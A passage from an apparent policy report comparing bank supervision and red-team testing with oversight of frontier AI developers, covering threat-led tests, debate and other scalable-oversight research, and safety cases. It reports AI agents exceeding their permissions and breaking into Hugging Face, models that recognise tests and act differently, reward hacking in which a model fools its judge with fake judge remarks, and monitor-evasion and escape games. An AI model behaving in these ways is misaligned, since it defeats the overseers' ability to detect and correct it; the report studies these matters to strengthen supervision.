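The third row shows the main gap. The EU requires developers to keep a standard set of documents and to notify the Commission when a model passes a set amount of training computation. These requirements mostly produce descriptions of individual models. They don't yet produce an equivalent of the repo data, for which every developer would report the same quantities, defined the same way, at the same time.

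An AI version could require each frontier developer to run the same tests every quarter on its most capable internal model and report how often its agents had exceeded their permissions. Charnock and colleagues' 90-day reports would be a start if every developer had to use the same format. The OFR expected about 40 firms to cover more than 90% of uncleared bilateral repo. A few companies would probably cover most of frontier AI, so the cost per company matters more than the number of forms.

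If a research office had received OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face attack in 2026, it could have asked all developers to search their old evaluation records, as Anthropic did on its own. Shared incident data would also let the office look for misuse that no single company can recognise, such as an attacker who splits a dangerous project into harmless-looking requests and sends them to several companies' models.

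The office would need a common identifier for each version of each model to do this. Without one, it might count a single faulty model as three problems if three businesses called the model by different names.

The comparison with repo has limits. A repo trade has a price, a date and two parties, and it meant much the same thing in 2025 as in 2015. Developers could reasonably disagree about what counts as an agent exceeding its permissions, and a capability test may be useless a year after the office adopts it. An AI research office would therefore need authority to change its questions without a new rule each time. If it could change them on two months' notice, the AI time horizon would grow by a factor of about 1.4 before the new answers began to arrive, compared with 54 on the OFR's timetable.

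### Does research without power shorten the lag?

A research office can help a regulator detect danger sooner when the danger is spread across companies, and a permanent expert staff can work out what the data mean more quickly. Such an office would have helped with Long-Term Capital Management, because regulators didn't know the fund's total exposure across its counterparties. It would have been much less useful with Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors already had the figures and might have discounted another office's report too.

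Like an embedded team without authority, such an office can't make anyone decide or act sooner, and it may cause delay if supervisors wait for its analysis. The SEC didn't wait in the repo market, where it adopted its clearing requirement a year before the first compulsory data arrived. Those data can't have prompted the requirement, but they may help officials judge whether it works.

The European arrangement is better designed in this respect, because the experts send their alerts to an office whose parent body can give orders. The Commission could still do nothing, as the American Council usually has. A legislature could make that harder by requiring the supervisor to answer each formal warning in writing within, say, 30 days, and to publish the answer once it is safe. The supervisor could still reject the warning, but it would have to give its reasons while others still had time to object.

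## Tests that copy current attackers: CBEST and TIBER-EU

Examiners' lists of known dangers go out of date. Financial regulators partly address this problem for cyberattacks with threat-led penetration tests. Experts first research who might target a particular bank, and how. The bank then has other experts attack its live systems using the current methods of real criminals or hostile states. The attacks change between tests as these methods change, though the procedure stays much the same.

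The Bank of England launched its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. The European Central Bank (ECB) followed in 2018 with TIBER-EU, short for threat intelligence-based ethical red teaming. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has since made such tests compulsory for many of the most important financial firms.

### Scans, ordinary tests and threat-led tests

In a vulnerability scan, the simplest kind of security test, software checks a firm's computers against a list of known flaws. It can run every day, but it finds only what is on the list. In an ordinary penetration test, a person tries to break into a particular system and may combine several small flaws that a scanner would report separately. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which contains the detailed rules for the compulsory tests, notes that ordinary tests often cover one system in isolation. They don't show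 how an attack on the whole firm, including its staff and procedures, would turn out.

A criminal might persuade a bank's help desk to reset an employee's password, then use that employee's account to reach the payment system. A scanner would not detect this, because the software worked as intended. A tester whose contract covered only the payment system would probably never contact the help desk. A threat-led test can follow the whole route and also shows whether anyone at the bank noticed.

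### The stages of a test

The Bank of England's guide for participants, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, describes a test led by the regulator. The bank being tested organises it and pays outside companies to carry it out. The regulator first chooses the services whose disruption could threaten the financial system, the bank or its customers. The bank then proposes the computer systems behind each service, and the two agree on the testers' goals, such as reading confidential data or stopping the service. This stage takes about six weeks, including hiring the outside companies.

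The few people at the bank who know about the test form a control group of senior staff, usually with only one specialist for each system, and refer to the project by a code name. The bank's security staff are not told because, the European Commission reasons, knowing would make them more alert than usual. The control group is at the top of the chain for handling security incidents, so it will hear if the defenders detect the attack and can stop them from treating it as a real emergency.

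An outside intelligence company then spends about ten weeks studying the bank as an attacker would. It looks for information that the bank has published or leaked, and for evidence about the groups most likely to attack. It uses this to write scenarios, each with an attacker, a motive and a target. The Bank of England wants the scenarios to cover probable attacks rather than every possible one. The regulator reviews the scenarios and the testers' draft plan at a three-hour workshop.

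The testers, known as the red team, have about 14 weeks to plan the attack, carry it out and review the results. They work on live systems unless the law or ethics prevents it, report progress about once a week, and must stop if the control group thinks they could do damage. If they get stuck, the control group can give them a "leg-up" by letting them past one barrier so they have time to test the next. Real attackers may have months to prepare and don't have to obey the law, so a bank that holds out for a few weeks has not proved itself secure. The testers therefore also report at the end what they think they could have done with more time.

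The defenders learn that the attack was a test only after it is over. Under the EU rules, they and the testers must replay it together within ten weeks, going through what each side did. They then explore other attacks together, an exercise called purple teaming. A bank can learn from the replay that an alarm went off and nobody followed it up, which a list of technical flaws would not reveal.

Finally, the bank writes a remediation plan. In the EU, the plan must give the root cause of each weakness, who is responsible for the repair, when it should be finished and the risk of doing nothing. CBEST has no pass mark. The regulator comments on the plan and follows the repairs for six to twelve months, or longer. In the EU, the authority also issues an attestation, which certifies that the bank ran the test properly, not that its defences are good.

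This procedure narrows the expertise gap. A supervisor needs a lot of technical knowledge to judge from a bank's security policy whether the policy would work, but much less to understand that testers reached the payment system undetected. A failed attack is harder to interpret because either the defences were strong or the testers were weak, so the value of a reassuring result depends heavily on the testers' skill.

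### British and European rules compared

The ECB revised the TIBER-EU handbook in February 2025 to match the deadlines in the DORA legislation and to make purple teaming compulsory (ECB, *TIBER-EU Framework updated to align with DORA*, 2025). In November it issued a guide to using TIBER-EU for the large banks it supervises directly (Regulation Tomorrow, 2025). The ECB had already suggested that authorities and firms would struggle to run the tests from the legal rules alone (A&O Shearman, *European Central Bank Publishes Paper on TIBER-EU*).

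| | CBEST | Compulsory EU tests |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Those the regulator selects, volunteers, and some firms after an incident | Systemically important banks, clearing houses and securities depositories, plus the largest payment firms, trading venues and insurers |
| Testers | Outside companies with CBEST accreditation | Outside companies, or the firm's own staff if the authority approves; outsiders at least every third test |
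| Intelligence | An accredited outside company | Always an outside company |
| Attack phase | About 14 weeks, including planning and review | At least 12 weeks |
| Frequency | No fixed interval | At least every three years, though the authority can change this |
| Several countries | Possible if all the authorities agree and the test meets CBEST's minimum criteria | One authority leads, and others can observe or take part |

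The three-year interval comes from Article 26 of DORA, reproduced in Springlex's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022). Authorities can exempt a firm in the listed categories if its risks don't justify a test, and can add firms from outside those categories.

Without mutual recognition, a bank that operates in ten countries could face ten tests of the same systems. When the lead authority announces a test, the authorities in the other countries concerned have 20 working days to ask to observe or to assign a test manager of their own. They can then rely on one attestation.

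Because the bank hires its own testers, both schemes include safeguards. In Britain, the testers must tell the regulator if they suspect that the bank has left weak systems out of the test, warned its security staff or pressed for a favourable report. In the EU, a bank can't hire testers whom the authority considers unqualified. Evaluators who depend on AI companies for access would benefit from similar rules, especially a duty to report manipulation.

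The European Commission also encourages authorities to keep the officials who manage a test from supervising the same firm during the test, citing learning and confidentiality. A bank will presumably be more open about its weaknesses with officials who won't soon be rating it.

### What the tests have found

Regulators once shared CBEST's findings only with the firms that took part, but they have published a summary each year since 2023, according to Linklaters (2023). The latest, the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025), covers 13 assessments, in which the testers used 469 tactics successfully, an average of 36 per assessment. Without the number that failed, this can't show how strong the defences were. The weaknesses, however, were mostly familiar:

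- some systems lacked security updates;
- staff kept passwords in spreadsheets and shared folders;
- some help desks hardly checked who was contacting them;
- networks had too few internal barriers, so an intruder could move from one system to another;
- monitoring missed the early stages of attacks.

The firms meanwhile rated their own use of threat intelligence above target in every area. They may have been right, since a firm can know a lot about its attackers and still have weak passwords. But the contrast is a good reason to make firms demonstrate their security as well as describe it.

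American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* quotes regulators as saying that their findings "continue to highlight gaps" in basic defences. Different firms take part each year, so this does not necessarily mean that firms ignore their results. Up-to-date intelligence was probably not essential for finding missing updates and exposed passwords, because a good checklist would also have found them. This weakens one argument for threat-led testing, but the tests added proof that attackers could combine ordinary weaknesses to reach an important service.

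### Testers are scarce

The EU rules imply a minimum amount of skilled labour. The intelligence team needs at least two people and the red team at least three, and each team's manager must have five years' experience. If they all work full time, for the typical four weeks of intelligence work and the minimum 12 weeks of attack, they need

2 × 4 + 3 × 12 = 44 person-weeks

or most of a year's work for one expert. That excludes report writing, the bank's own staff and the authority's test managers. Outside testers must also provide five references from earlier assignments, which makes it hard for new companies to enter the market.

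In exceptional cases, the rules let a firm that can't find fully qualified providers hire others if it manages the added risk. In Britain, the length of a test depends partly on when accredited companies are available. The Bank of England also wants firms to change testers between assessments because new testers bring different methods, but this is harder in a small market.

The Bank of England and its fellow regulators introduced a companion scheme called STAR-FS in 2024 to extend this kind of testing to more firms, which will presumably increase demand for testers. If the EU tested the same firms every year instead of every three years, it would need three times as much labour.

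### Current attacks, old results

A threat-led test is up to date when it starts, but a bank may then rely on the results for three years. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. The table shows how much that length would grow at this rate over the periods that matter for testing.

| Period | Length | Growth |
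|---|---|---|
| CBEST's testing phase | 14 weeks | 1.6-fold |
| A whole CBEST assessment | 9 to 12 months | 4- to 6-fold |
| The assessment and the repairs | 15 to 24 months | 9- to 35-fold |
| Between compulsory EU tests | 36 months | About 200-fold |

The estimate may already be too slow. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, the institute found that newer models were ahead of its earlier trend. It also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. If the same rate applied to cyber tasks, the time horizon would grow about 380-fold in three years. By May, the institute had also tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos, the first model to complete one of its simulated corporate networks, according to City AM's *AI security officials warn on Anthropic model as Bank to hold meeting*.

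If models were limited to one-hour tasks at one test, 200-fold growth would mean they could complete 200-hour tasks, or five weeks of full-time work, by the next. Attacks wouldn't necessarily become 200 times more frequent or harmful, and defenders will have better models too. Success on a simulated network also doesn't guarantee success against a large bank. The institute concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems without human help, according to Raconteur's *UK Regulators and Banks to Hold Urgent Meeting*.

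Threat-led tests also have a margin of safety, because their scenarios often copy the most capable attackers. In 2025 these were mainly hostile states, organised criminals and malicious insiders. A state's hackers could already devote months of expert work to one bank, so AI may help weaker groups more. Those groups could soon do what only a state can do now. A test that imitated a state in 2025 may therefore still be a fair guide to what an ordinary criminal gang could do in 2028.

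A bank learns much less from such a test about how it would cope with fast or simultaneous attacks. A red team works carefully for weeks and tries not to cause damage, so the results don't show whether the defenders could handle 20 attacks at once, or one that was over in an hour. They also reveal little about how quickly the bank could repair a flaw that attackers had just discovered. Raj Abrol, in *Why Mythos could destroy Britain's banking industry*, says that a bank may need months to approve and install a repair while an attacker with AI needs hours to find the weak point. His figures are illustrations rather than measurements, but CBEST's own timetable for repairs suggests he is right about the banks.

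More frequent tests would help only up to a point. An assessment takes most of a year and the repairs often take another, so a bank that started a new test every year would often be testing systems it was still fixing. The EU's procedure can be slower. Not counting waits for official approval, about 14 months pass between the authority's notice and the remediation plan if the bank takes all the time the rules allow and the attack lasts the minimum 12 weeks.

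Both schemes leave some room for new threats within a test. CBEST's intelligence company stays involved during the simulated attack and can add new information, so testers can try a new method of attack without waiting for the next assessment. In the EU, a test has at least three scenarios, and one of them can involve an attacker who does not yet exist, if the threat could plausibly develop. A bank could use that scenario to test its defences against next year's AI, but the others must follow evidence about present attackers.

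Cheaper tests can fill some of the gap between full threat-led tests. DORA requires ordinary security tests of critical systems at least once a year and after major changes or incidents, according to *DORA* by the Austrian regulator FMA. These triggers concern the firm's own technology, so an AI model that suddenly made attackers more capable might not lead to an extra test. An authority worried about such a model could still use its power to require threat-led tests more often.

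### What changed after Claude Mythos

Mythos gave the authorities a reason to reconsider, and they first responded by calling meetings. On 22 April 2026, a group led jointly by the Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance declared that the financial industry was "prepared" for the new models, but urged firms to use AI to defend themselves and to look for ways to automate their responses, according to CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. The industry was partly judging itself, and CBEST's latest findings were a good reason to doubt that judgement.

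The Bank of England also set up a forum for firms to share information about frontier AI. One of its articles, *Frontier AI*, covers how to build software around a model so that defenders can use it in a controlled way. With such tools, they could look for weaknesses continuously, which would suit the speed of the threat better than a test every few years. But a bank's own search isn't independent, and it doesn't test how well its staff would respond to an unexpected attack.

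According to Raconteur, the government was considering a different kind of testing in April, with standard tests for the AI models that British banks use. The Bank of England had warned that voluntary monitoring was not frequent or systematic enough. Such tests could help banks choose and control their own AI, but would do little about attackers who use other models.

The change most relevant to resilience came in November, when the Bank of England said it would include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 stress test of firms' ability to keep operating. It is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise responding to several cyber incidents at once (Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026)). Because a stress test can use an imagined event, the Bank doesn't have to wait for criminals to show how they would use a new model. The exercise covers simultaneous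 incidents, which a test of one bank can't. But neither the stress test nor the exercise involves breaking into a live system, and neither shortens the interval between full threat-led tests.

About eight months passed between the April meetings and the start of the test year. At the UK institute's February rate, the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete would more than triple in that time. The authorities moved faster than DORA's three-year cycle requires, but the threat would still have grown between their first discussions and the tests.

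### A threat-led test of an AI developer

A similar test of an AI company would begin with the functions whose failure could do the most harm. For a frontier developer, these would probably include storing its models, controlling what its AI agents can access and blocking dangerous requests.

**Security.** Could an outsider, a supplier or a dishonest employee steal a model or use one without permission? This is the closest to CBEST, which already requires intelligence companies to consider insiders and suppliers. The risk is realistic. According to Raconteur, people in a private online forum reportedly gained access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's suppliers, which an intelligence company studying Anthropic would have had good reason to examine.

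A threat-led test of safeguards would check whether a user could get the model to help with something the company prohibits. The testers would copy the methods people were using to misuse models at the time, and try them on the service that customers use. A developer may test its safeguards before release, but a threat-led test would also show whether staff notice a determined user and how long they take to close the account.

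**Response.** A test can show who decides what to do after a serious warning, and how fast staff can cut off an agent or withdraw a model. If OpenAI had secretly tested its engineers with traffic like that of May 2026, it could have learned how long they took to understand such a warning before the outcome of a real attack depended on it. A supervisor would probably learn more about supervisory lag from this subject than from the other two, because it covers more than detection.

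The nearest equivalents in AI are small. METR's early test of Anthropic's monitoring took one researcher three weeks. The EU requires at least three people for 12 weeks for the attack phase, which is 12 times as much work. It also requires separate research into likely attackers. AI companies could afford tests that large, but they would compete with banks for testers, few of whom are likely to know how a frontier developer's systems work.

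Intelligence about attackers would have to come from several sources. Security companies and national agencies know which states and criminals steal valuable technology. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre already sends warnings to firms that sign up and contributes observations to the CBEST reports. The UK AI Security Institute could add information on how current models can help an attacker. Under the EU rules for finance, an authority can give intelligence companies a general description of the threats to a sector, which they then adapt to one firm. Public bodies could write such a description for AI more often than any developer goes through a full test.

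However, developers have the best evidence about misuse in their own records, because they can see how people try to get around their safeguards. A developer that supplied all the intelligence for its own test could leave out the attacks it handled worst. EU rules avoid this by requiring an outside intelligence company, though that company may still consult the control group. AI developers could report attacks in confidence to a public body, which would combine the reports and pass the common patterns to every tester. An attack that worked against one company could then be included in another's test the next month.

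### When the model is the problem

An intelligence report can describe only attackers who have left some evidence. A new AI model may do something that nobody intended and no earlier model did, so testers have no attacker to copy. A report on OpenAI's likely attackers, written in the spring of 2026, would probably have listed states, criminals, insiders and suppliers, but not the company's own agents, which broke into Hugging Face that July. Now that this attack has happened, testers can use it as a scenario for every developer.

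Testers could play the part of a model acting as a malicious insider, as METR's researcher did at Anthropic. Like an insider, a model has legitimate access and information about the company's systems, and can do harm without breaking in. Such a test can expose gaps in monitoring even if no current model would behave this way.

But a person playing the model chooses and pursues a goal as a person would. A real model may pursue a goal the testers wouldn't think of, or run as hundreds of copies working at once, so a company that catches the impersonator can't be sure of catching the model. Testers could use AI agents to imitate the many copies, but someone would still have to decide what those agents should attempt.

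Secrecy is also harder to maintain at an AI company. A bank hides the test from its defenders by telling only a small control group of senior people. An AI company's defenders may include AI systems that read staff messages and documents, so the control group would have to keep its plans where those systems cannot read them. If the test is meant to show how the model behaves, the model must not detect that it is being tested, and some recent models show signs of detecting tests. A model that behaved well only when it detected a test could make every result look too good, whereas bank security staff who discovered a test would distort only that test's result.

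## Judging systems that know more than the examiner

An examiner can understand that testers broke into a bank's payment system without being a hacker herself. Tests of many claims about AI models produce no such visible result. If a developer claims that its model can't help anyone build a biological weapon, or that the model has no hidden aims, an examiner has to weigh the evidence, and the model may know more about the subject than she does.

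An examiner can be at a disadvantage in three ways:

- **The company's staff know more than she does.** Examiners at large banks are often in this position. Other experts, perhaps at a rival company, can still check the staff's work.
- **The model knows more than she does in one field.** If it also outperforms the company's staff and every outside expert in that field, no person can fully check its work there unaided. She can still judge other things, such as whether the model stayed within its permissions.
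- **The model knows more than she does in every field that matters.** These would include computer security, persuasion and the methods of supervisors themselves.

Supervisors already face models that outperform nearly everyone in a few fields, as GPT-6 Astra's results in mathematics suggest. But the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in July 2026 fell short at open-ended research.

### How non-experts already judge experts

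Courts, journals, auditors and patients all have ways of dealing with people who know more than they do.

| Institution | How it works | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Court with opposing experts | A judge or jury hears an expert for each side, and each side's lawyer questions the other's expert | Experts of similar ability on both sides |
| Peer review | A journal editor asks specialists to look for faults in a paper | Specialists who don't depend on the author, and scientists who can repeat the work later |
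| Audit sampling | An auditor checks a random selection of transactions in detail | An auditor who can recognise an error in any item she opens |
| Second opinion | A patient asks another doctor before agreeing to an operation | Doctors who don't all make the same mistakes, and results that show who was right |

Most of these methods need independent experts of equal rank and outcomes that people can check later. A judge who knows no medicine can notice that one doctor cannot answer a question, but only if the opposing doctor is good enough to suggest the question. Everyone can learn from the outcomes which experts to trust next time.

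A supervisor can often meet both conditions when the company's staff know more than she does but its model doesn't. She could ask a competitor's engineer to check a developer's account for faults, though such people are hard to hire. If the model knows more than all the engineers, other AI models may be the only experts at its level. She also can't wait for the worst outcomes to find out who was right, and value-at-risk backtesting has the same problem.

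Second opinions from other models may add little, because independence matters as well as skill. If three advisers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

or about 90% of the time. Three copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their majority may still be right only about 80% of the time. Adding people who don't understand the question can even do harm. If each of three independent advisers is right just 40% of the time, the majority is right only 35% of the time.

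Audit sampling loses its value in a similar way. If an auditor checks n random items and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about

3/n

An auditor who catches every error and finds none in a sample of 300 items can conclude that the error rate is below 1%. But if she would notice only one error in ten, she can conclude only that the rate is below 10%, which a fully competent auditor could establish with 30 items.

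### When checking is easier than producing

Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,633 takes a while, but confirming that 89 × 97 works takes only seconds. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes the assumption that checking is easier than producing as fundamental to plans for weaker models to supervise stronger ones. How far this assumption holds depends on the kind of work.

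An examiner can judge a formally verified proof without following it or trusting its author. The author writes the proof in a computer language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from fixed rules, and a small program checks each step. The examiner only needs to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem means what the developer claims.

Suppose a model proves that a program never sends data outside the company. The proof might run to 50,000 lines and the theorem's statement to 20. If those 20 lines define "sending" as using the network, the program could still write the data to a disk that an outsider can read. The examiner's experts can therefore concentrate on the 20 lines.

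*FormalJudge* (2026) reports a similar advantage in detecting deception by AI agents. Its experiments paired judges and agents of four sizes, from 7 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents got larger, and reasoning at length didn't reliably help them, because the agents' false accounts were coherent. With formal verification, even the smallest judge remained accurate on the largest agents, but formal methods can check only what someone has stated precisely.

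A judge can also fail to make an easy check. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, describes a school problem in which three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A small model explained each step correctly but got a total of 31 instead of 41. A judge model nearly five times its size accepted the answer.

Long research results are hard to check. Suppose a model reports that a new training method makes other models safer, and its argument has 1,000 steps, including experiments, code and statistical choices. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being sound, there is only a 37% chance that they all are. If one step is flawed, an examiner who checks 50 at random has a 5% chance of checking that one, and she still has to recognise the flaw. Repeating all the experiments could cost as much as the original research, and wouldn't help if the model had measured the wrong thing.

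Sometimes a judge can check an answer well only if she could have produced one. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) describes a test in which AI judges had to commit to their own solution to a programming problem before scoring someone else's. This made the judges that could solve the problems more accurate but made the one that couldn't less accurate, so extra effort may not help an examiner who can't do the work.

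Claims about a model's motives are harder still to check, because there is no answer to recompute. The examiner can ask the model why it did something, but its explanation has "no necessary connection with the truth" (Reed, Austria and colleagues, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, 2026). She can also study what the model does. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks for the sake of long-term goals. He also said that people may not learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. Models can sometimes recognise a test and act differently, which weakens any evidence from their behaviour.

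### Letting models argue

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let a less capable judge reliably supervise a more capable system. Debate is one of the best known. Two equally matched models argue for different answers, like opposing experts in court, and a weaker model or a person decides which answer is right. Supporters hope that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges couldn't. A tool marked which quotations came from the text. For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. The table shows how often judges chose correctly between two answers.

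| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, but making the single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. This is a good reason for a supervisor not to rely on one expert witness, however impressive.

However, these judges could have understood the story if they had had it, so the experiment mostly tested a lack of information rather than a lack of expertise.

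*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) came closer to testing the expertise gap. Judges saw a whole programming task or visual logic puzzle, along with a stronger model's answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the answer. In three of five pairs of models, judges scored 7 to 16 percentage points higher with the critic than when they heard only the stronger model defend its answer, mostly because they accepted fewer wrong answers. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

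Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that didn't improve, judges treated the critic's view as testimony and checked much less after hearing it. Bank examiners can make the same mistake, as the OCC did in the London Whale case. Five pairs are too few to establish a general law, but a supervisor could test both conditions on old cases before relying on a critic.

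In the same experiments, a single independent critique gave most of the benefit and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable, so an agency might not need to stage long debates.

The largest recent test with people had more modest results. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 participants online and gave them questions about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. They chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each question in three turns of up to 100 words each.

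Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41% to 58%, while hearing from a single adviser didn't improve it. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for confident people, raised accuracy from 46% to 65%, but group discussion after the debate added nothing. Guessing would have been right half the time, so debate mainly helped people recover from false beliefs and didn't make them reliable.

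AI judges did less well. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, from 72% to 48%. An agency therefore can't assume that a small AI judge will benefit from debate as a person does. In panels of seven AI judges, discussion after the debate raised accuracy by six points when the panel contained different models but didn't help when all seven were copies of one model, which fits the earlier point about second opinions.

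### What happens as the gap widens

A supervisor also needs to know whether a method that works now will work on the next model. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different ability play four games in which a monitor tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping. They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the opponent's rating in a particular game is D points higher than the monitor's, the monitor should win with probability

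1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

This gives a player a 50% chance of beating an equal opponent and a 9% chance of beating one rated 400 points higher. General ability doesn't translate directly into skill at a given game, so Engels and colleagues measured how the two were related. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed against a model 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability.

| Game | What the monitor has to do | Estimated success |
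|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimated benefit of debate has almost disappeared. Its figure is far higher than the rest, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time. The other figures are low and fall further as the gap grows.

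The details are a little more encouraging. In debate, more capable judges did better, and more capable debaters were no harder to judge. More capable models succeeded more often at planting faults in code, but mainly because more of their faults worked. They were no better at hiding the faults that worked.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Smaller gaps in ability make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only 59% of the time. A developer that replaces its models every few months could go through five steps in a couple of years.

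The games are much simpler than real supervision. Researchers told the models to act deceptively, and a model that describes an escape in a story may not be able to carry one out. The direction of the results is therefore more informative than the percentages.

### Models that learn to fool their judge

Developers use judges in training as well as in tests. They reward a model when the judge approves of its answer, so the model may learn to satisfy the judge without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. A supervisor's test could have the same effect if developers trained their models to pass it.

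Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, gave an early reason for hope. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2, and found that GPT-4 did better than its teacher. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

(S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak teacher's accuracy, S is the strong model's accuracy after learning from that teacher, and C is its accuracy after learning from correct answers. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Results were poor on predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer, which is closer to how developers shape a model's behaviour.

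This suggests that a model can learn more from a mediocre teacher than the teacher knows. But calculating C requires correct answers, which nobody would have if the model were ahead of every expert, so a supervisor couldn't use it to check whether the model had learned the right lesson. The researchers also warned that future models may be better at imitating human errors than GPT-4 was at imitating a weaker model's.

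Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, show how training against a fixed judge can go wrong. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when a less capable model accepted its solutions. The model being trained soon learned tricks, such as inserting remarks that seemed to come from the judge, and the judge's approval rose while the stronger model's accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, the stronger model used such tricks in about 90% of its answers.

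Adding a critic, whose reward increased when the judge rejected the solution, largely prevented this. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward, so the critic recovered 45% of the gap between the first and last figures. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters if nobody can measure accuracy to decide when to stop training.

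The team also had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer, because when it could write as much as it liked, it learned to overwhelm the judge with long objections and won almost every time. In a separate test, a critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but made slow progress when its task was to convince the judge of the truth. A supervisor could have the same trouble with a brilliant adviser whose warnings she doesn't understand.

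Wang's experiments suggest that it isn't enough for a judge to be more capable than the model it judges. He trained two small models against judges that were mostly larger. In one case, where the judge had six times as many parameters as the model, the share of answers it accepted rose from 57% to 91% during training, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less deeply, and this ability seemed to matter more than the size of the gap between judge and model. With only 12 pairings, Wang couldn't separate the two explanations statistically. Either explanation gives a supervisor reason to improve her own judgement and to withhold some of her tests from developers.

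### From the laboratory to supervision

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a frontier company using scalable oversight protocols in production. It also identifies no research on extending human oversight to very large volumes of AI output, such as the code and experiments produced by automated AI research. Companies may use such methods without disclosing it, but supervisors don't yet have an established practice to copy.

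Most of the experiments begin with a question that has a known right answer, but an examiner often has to find the question first. A debate over whether an agent's network traffic was harmless would have been useful at OpenAI in May 2026, but someone would have had to suspect the traffic before arranging the debate. Kenton and colleagues also point out that their judge and their stronger model had similar designs and training, so people may fail to understand a superior AI in quite different ways from that judge.

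The error rates would be high for a final decision. Suppose a developer makes 100 safety claims, of which five are false, and an examiner using debate is right 88% of the time on true and false claims alike. On average, she rejects 4.4 of the false claims and accepts 0.6, and she also rejects 11.4 of the true ones. Debate could help her choose about 16 claims to investigate properly, but approving the other 84 without further checks would be dangerous if a single false one could lead to a disaster.

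### Safety cases

Until scalable oversight is more reliable, supervisors can require a safety case from the developer. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries already use safety cases to argue that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) extends the idea to developing a model and using it inside the company, where much of the risk may arise before release.

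With a safety case, the developer must show that its system is safe enough, and the examiner looks for gaps. Under the American rules for a formal bank finding, by contrast, the examiner must show that a practice is unsafe. Schuett and colleagues assume that frontier AI developers are best placed to invent safety practices but have incentives that differ from the public interest, and a safety case suits both assumptions.

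A safety case has three main parts. A very small one might look like this:

- **Claim:** Our AI agents cannot contact an outside computer during training without staff finding out within ten minutes.
- **Argument:** All traffic passes through one gateway. Software checks everything at the gateway and alerts an engineer, who is always on duty.
- **Evidence:** A map of the network, a record of 500 staged attempts that the software caught, and the times at which engineers responded.

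An examiner could find several gaps here without knowing as much as the company's engineers. She could ask who checked that no other route leads out of the network. She could also apply the rule for clean samples, under which 500 attempts without a miss show only that the software misses less than about 0.6% of attempts. If agents made 10,000 similar attempts, up to 60 might get through.

Other gaps take more expertise to find. Staff staged the 500 attempts, and an agent might find a method they didn't think of. METR found a gap of this kind in Anthropic's monitoring. Staff can also receive an alert without understanding it, as OpenAI's engineers learned from the Hugging Face attack, so the claim should include a definition of "finding out".

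The examiner must also decide how much risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which doesn't specify how much risk is unacceptable. If the developer both sets that limit and writes the safety argument, it can meet its burden of proof by choosing a claim that is easy to prove.

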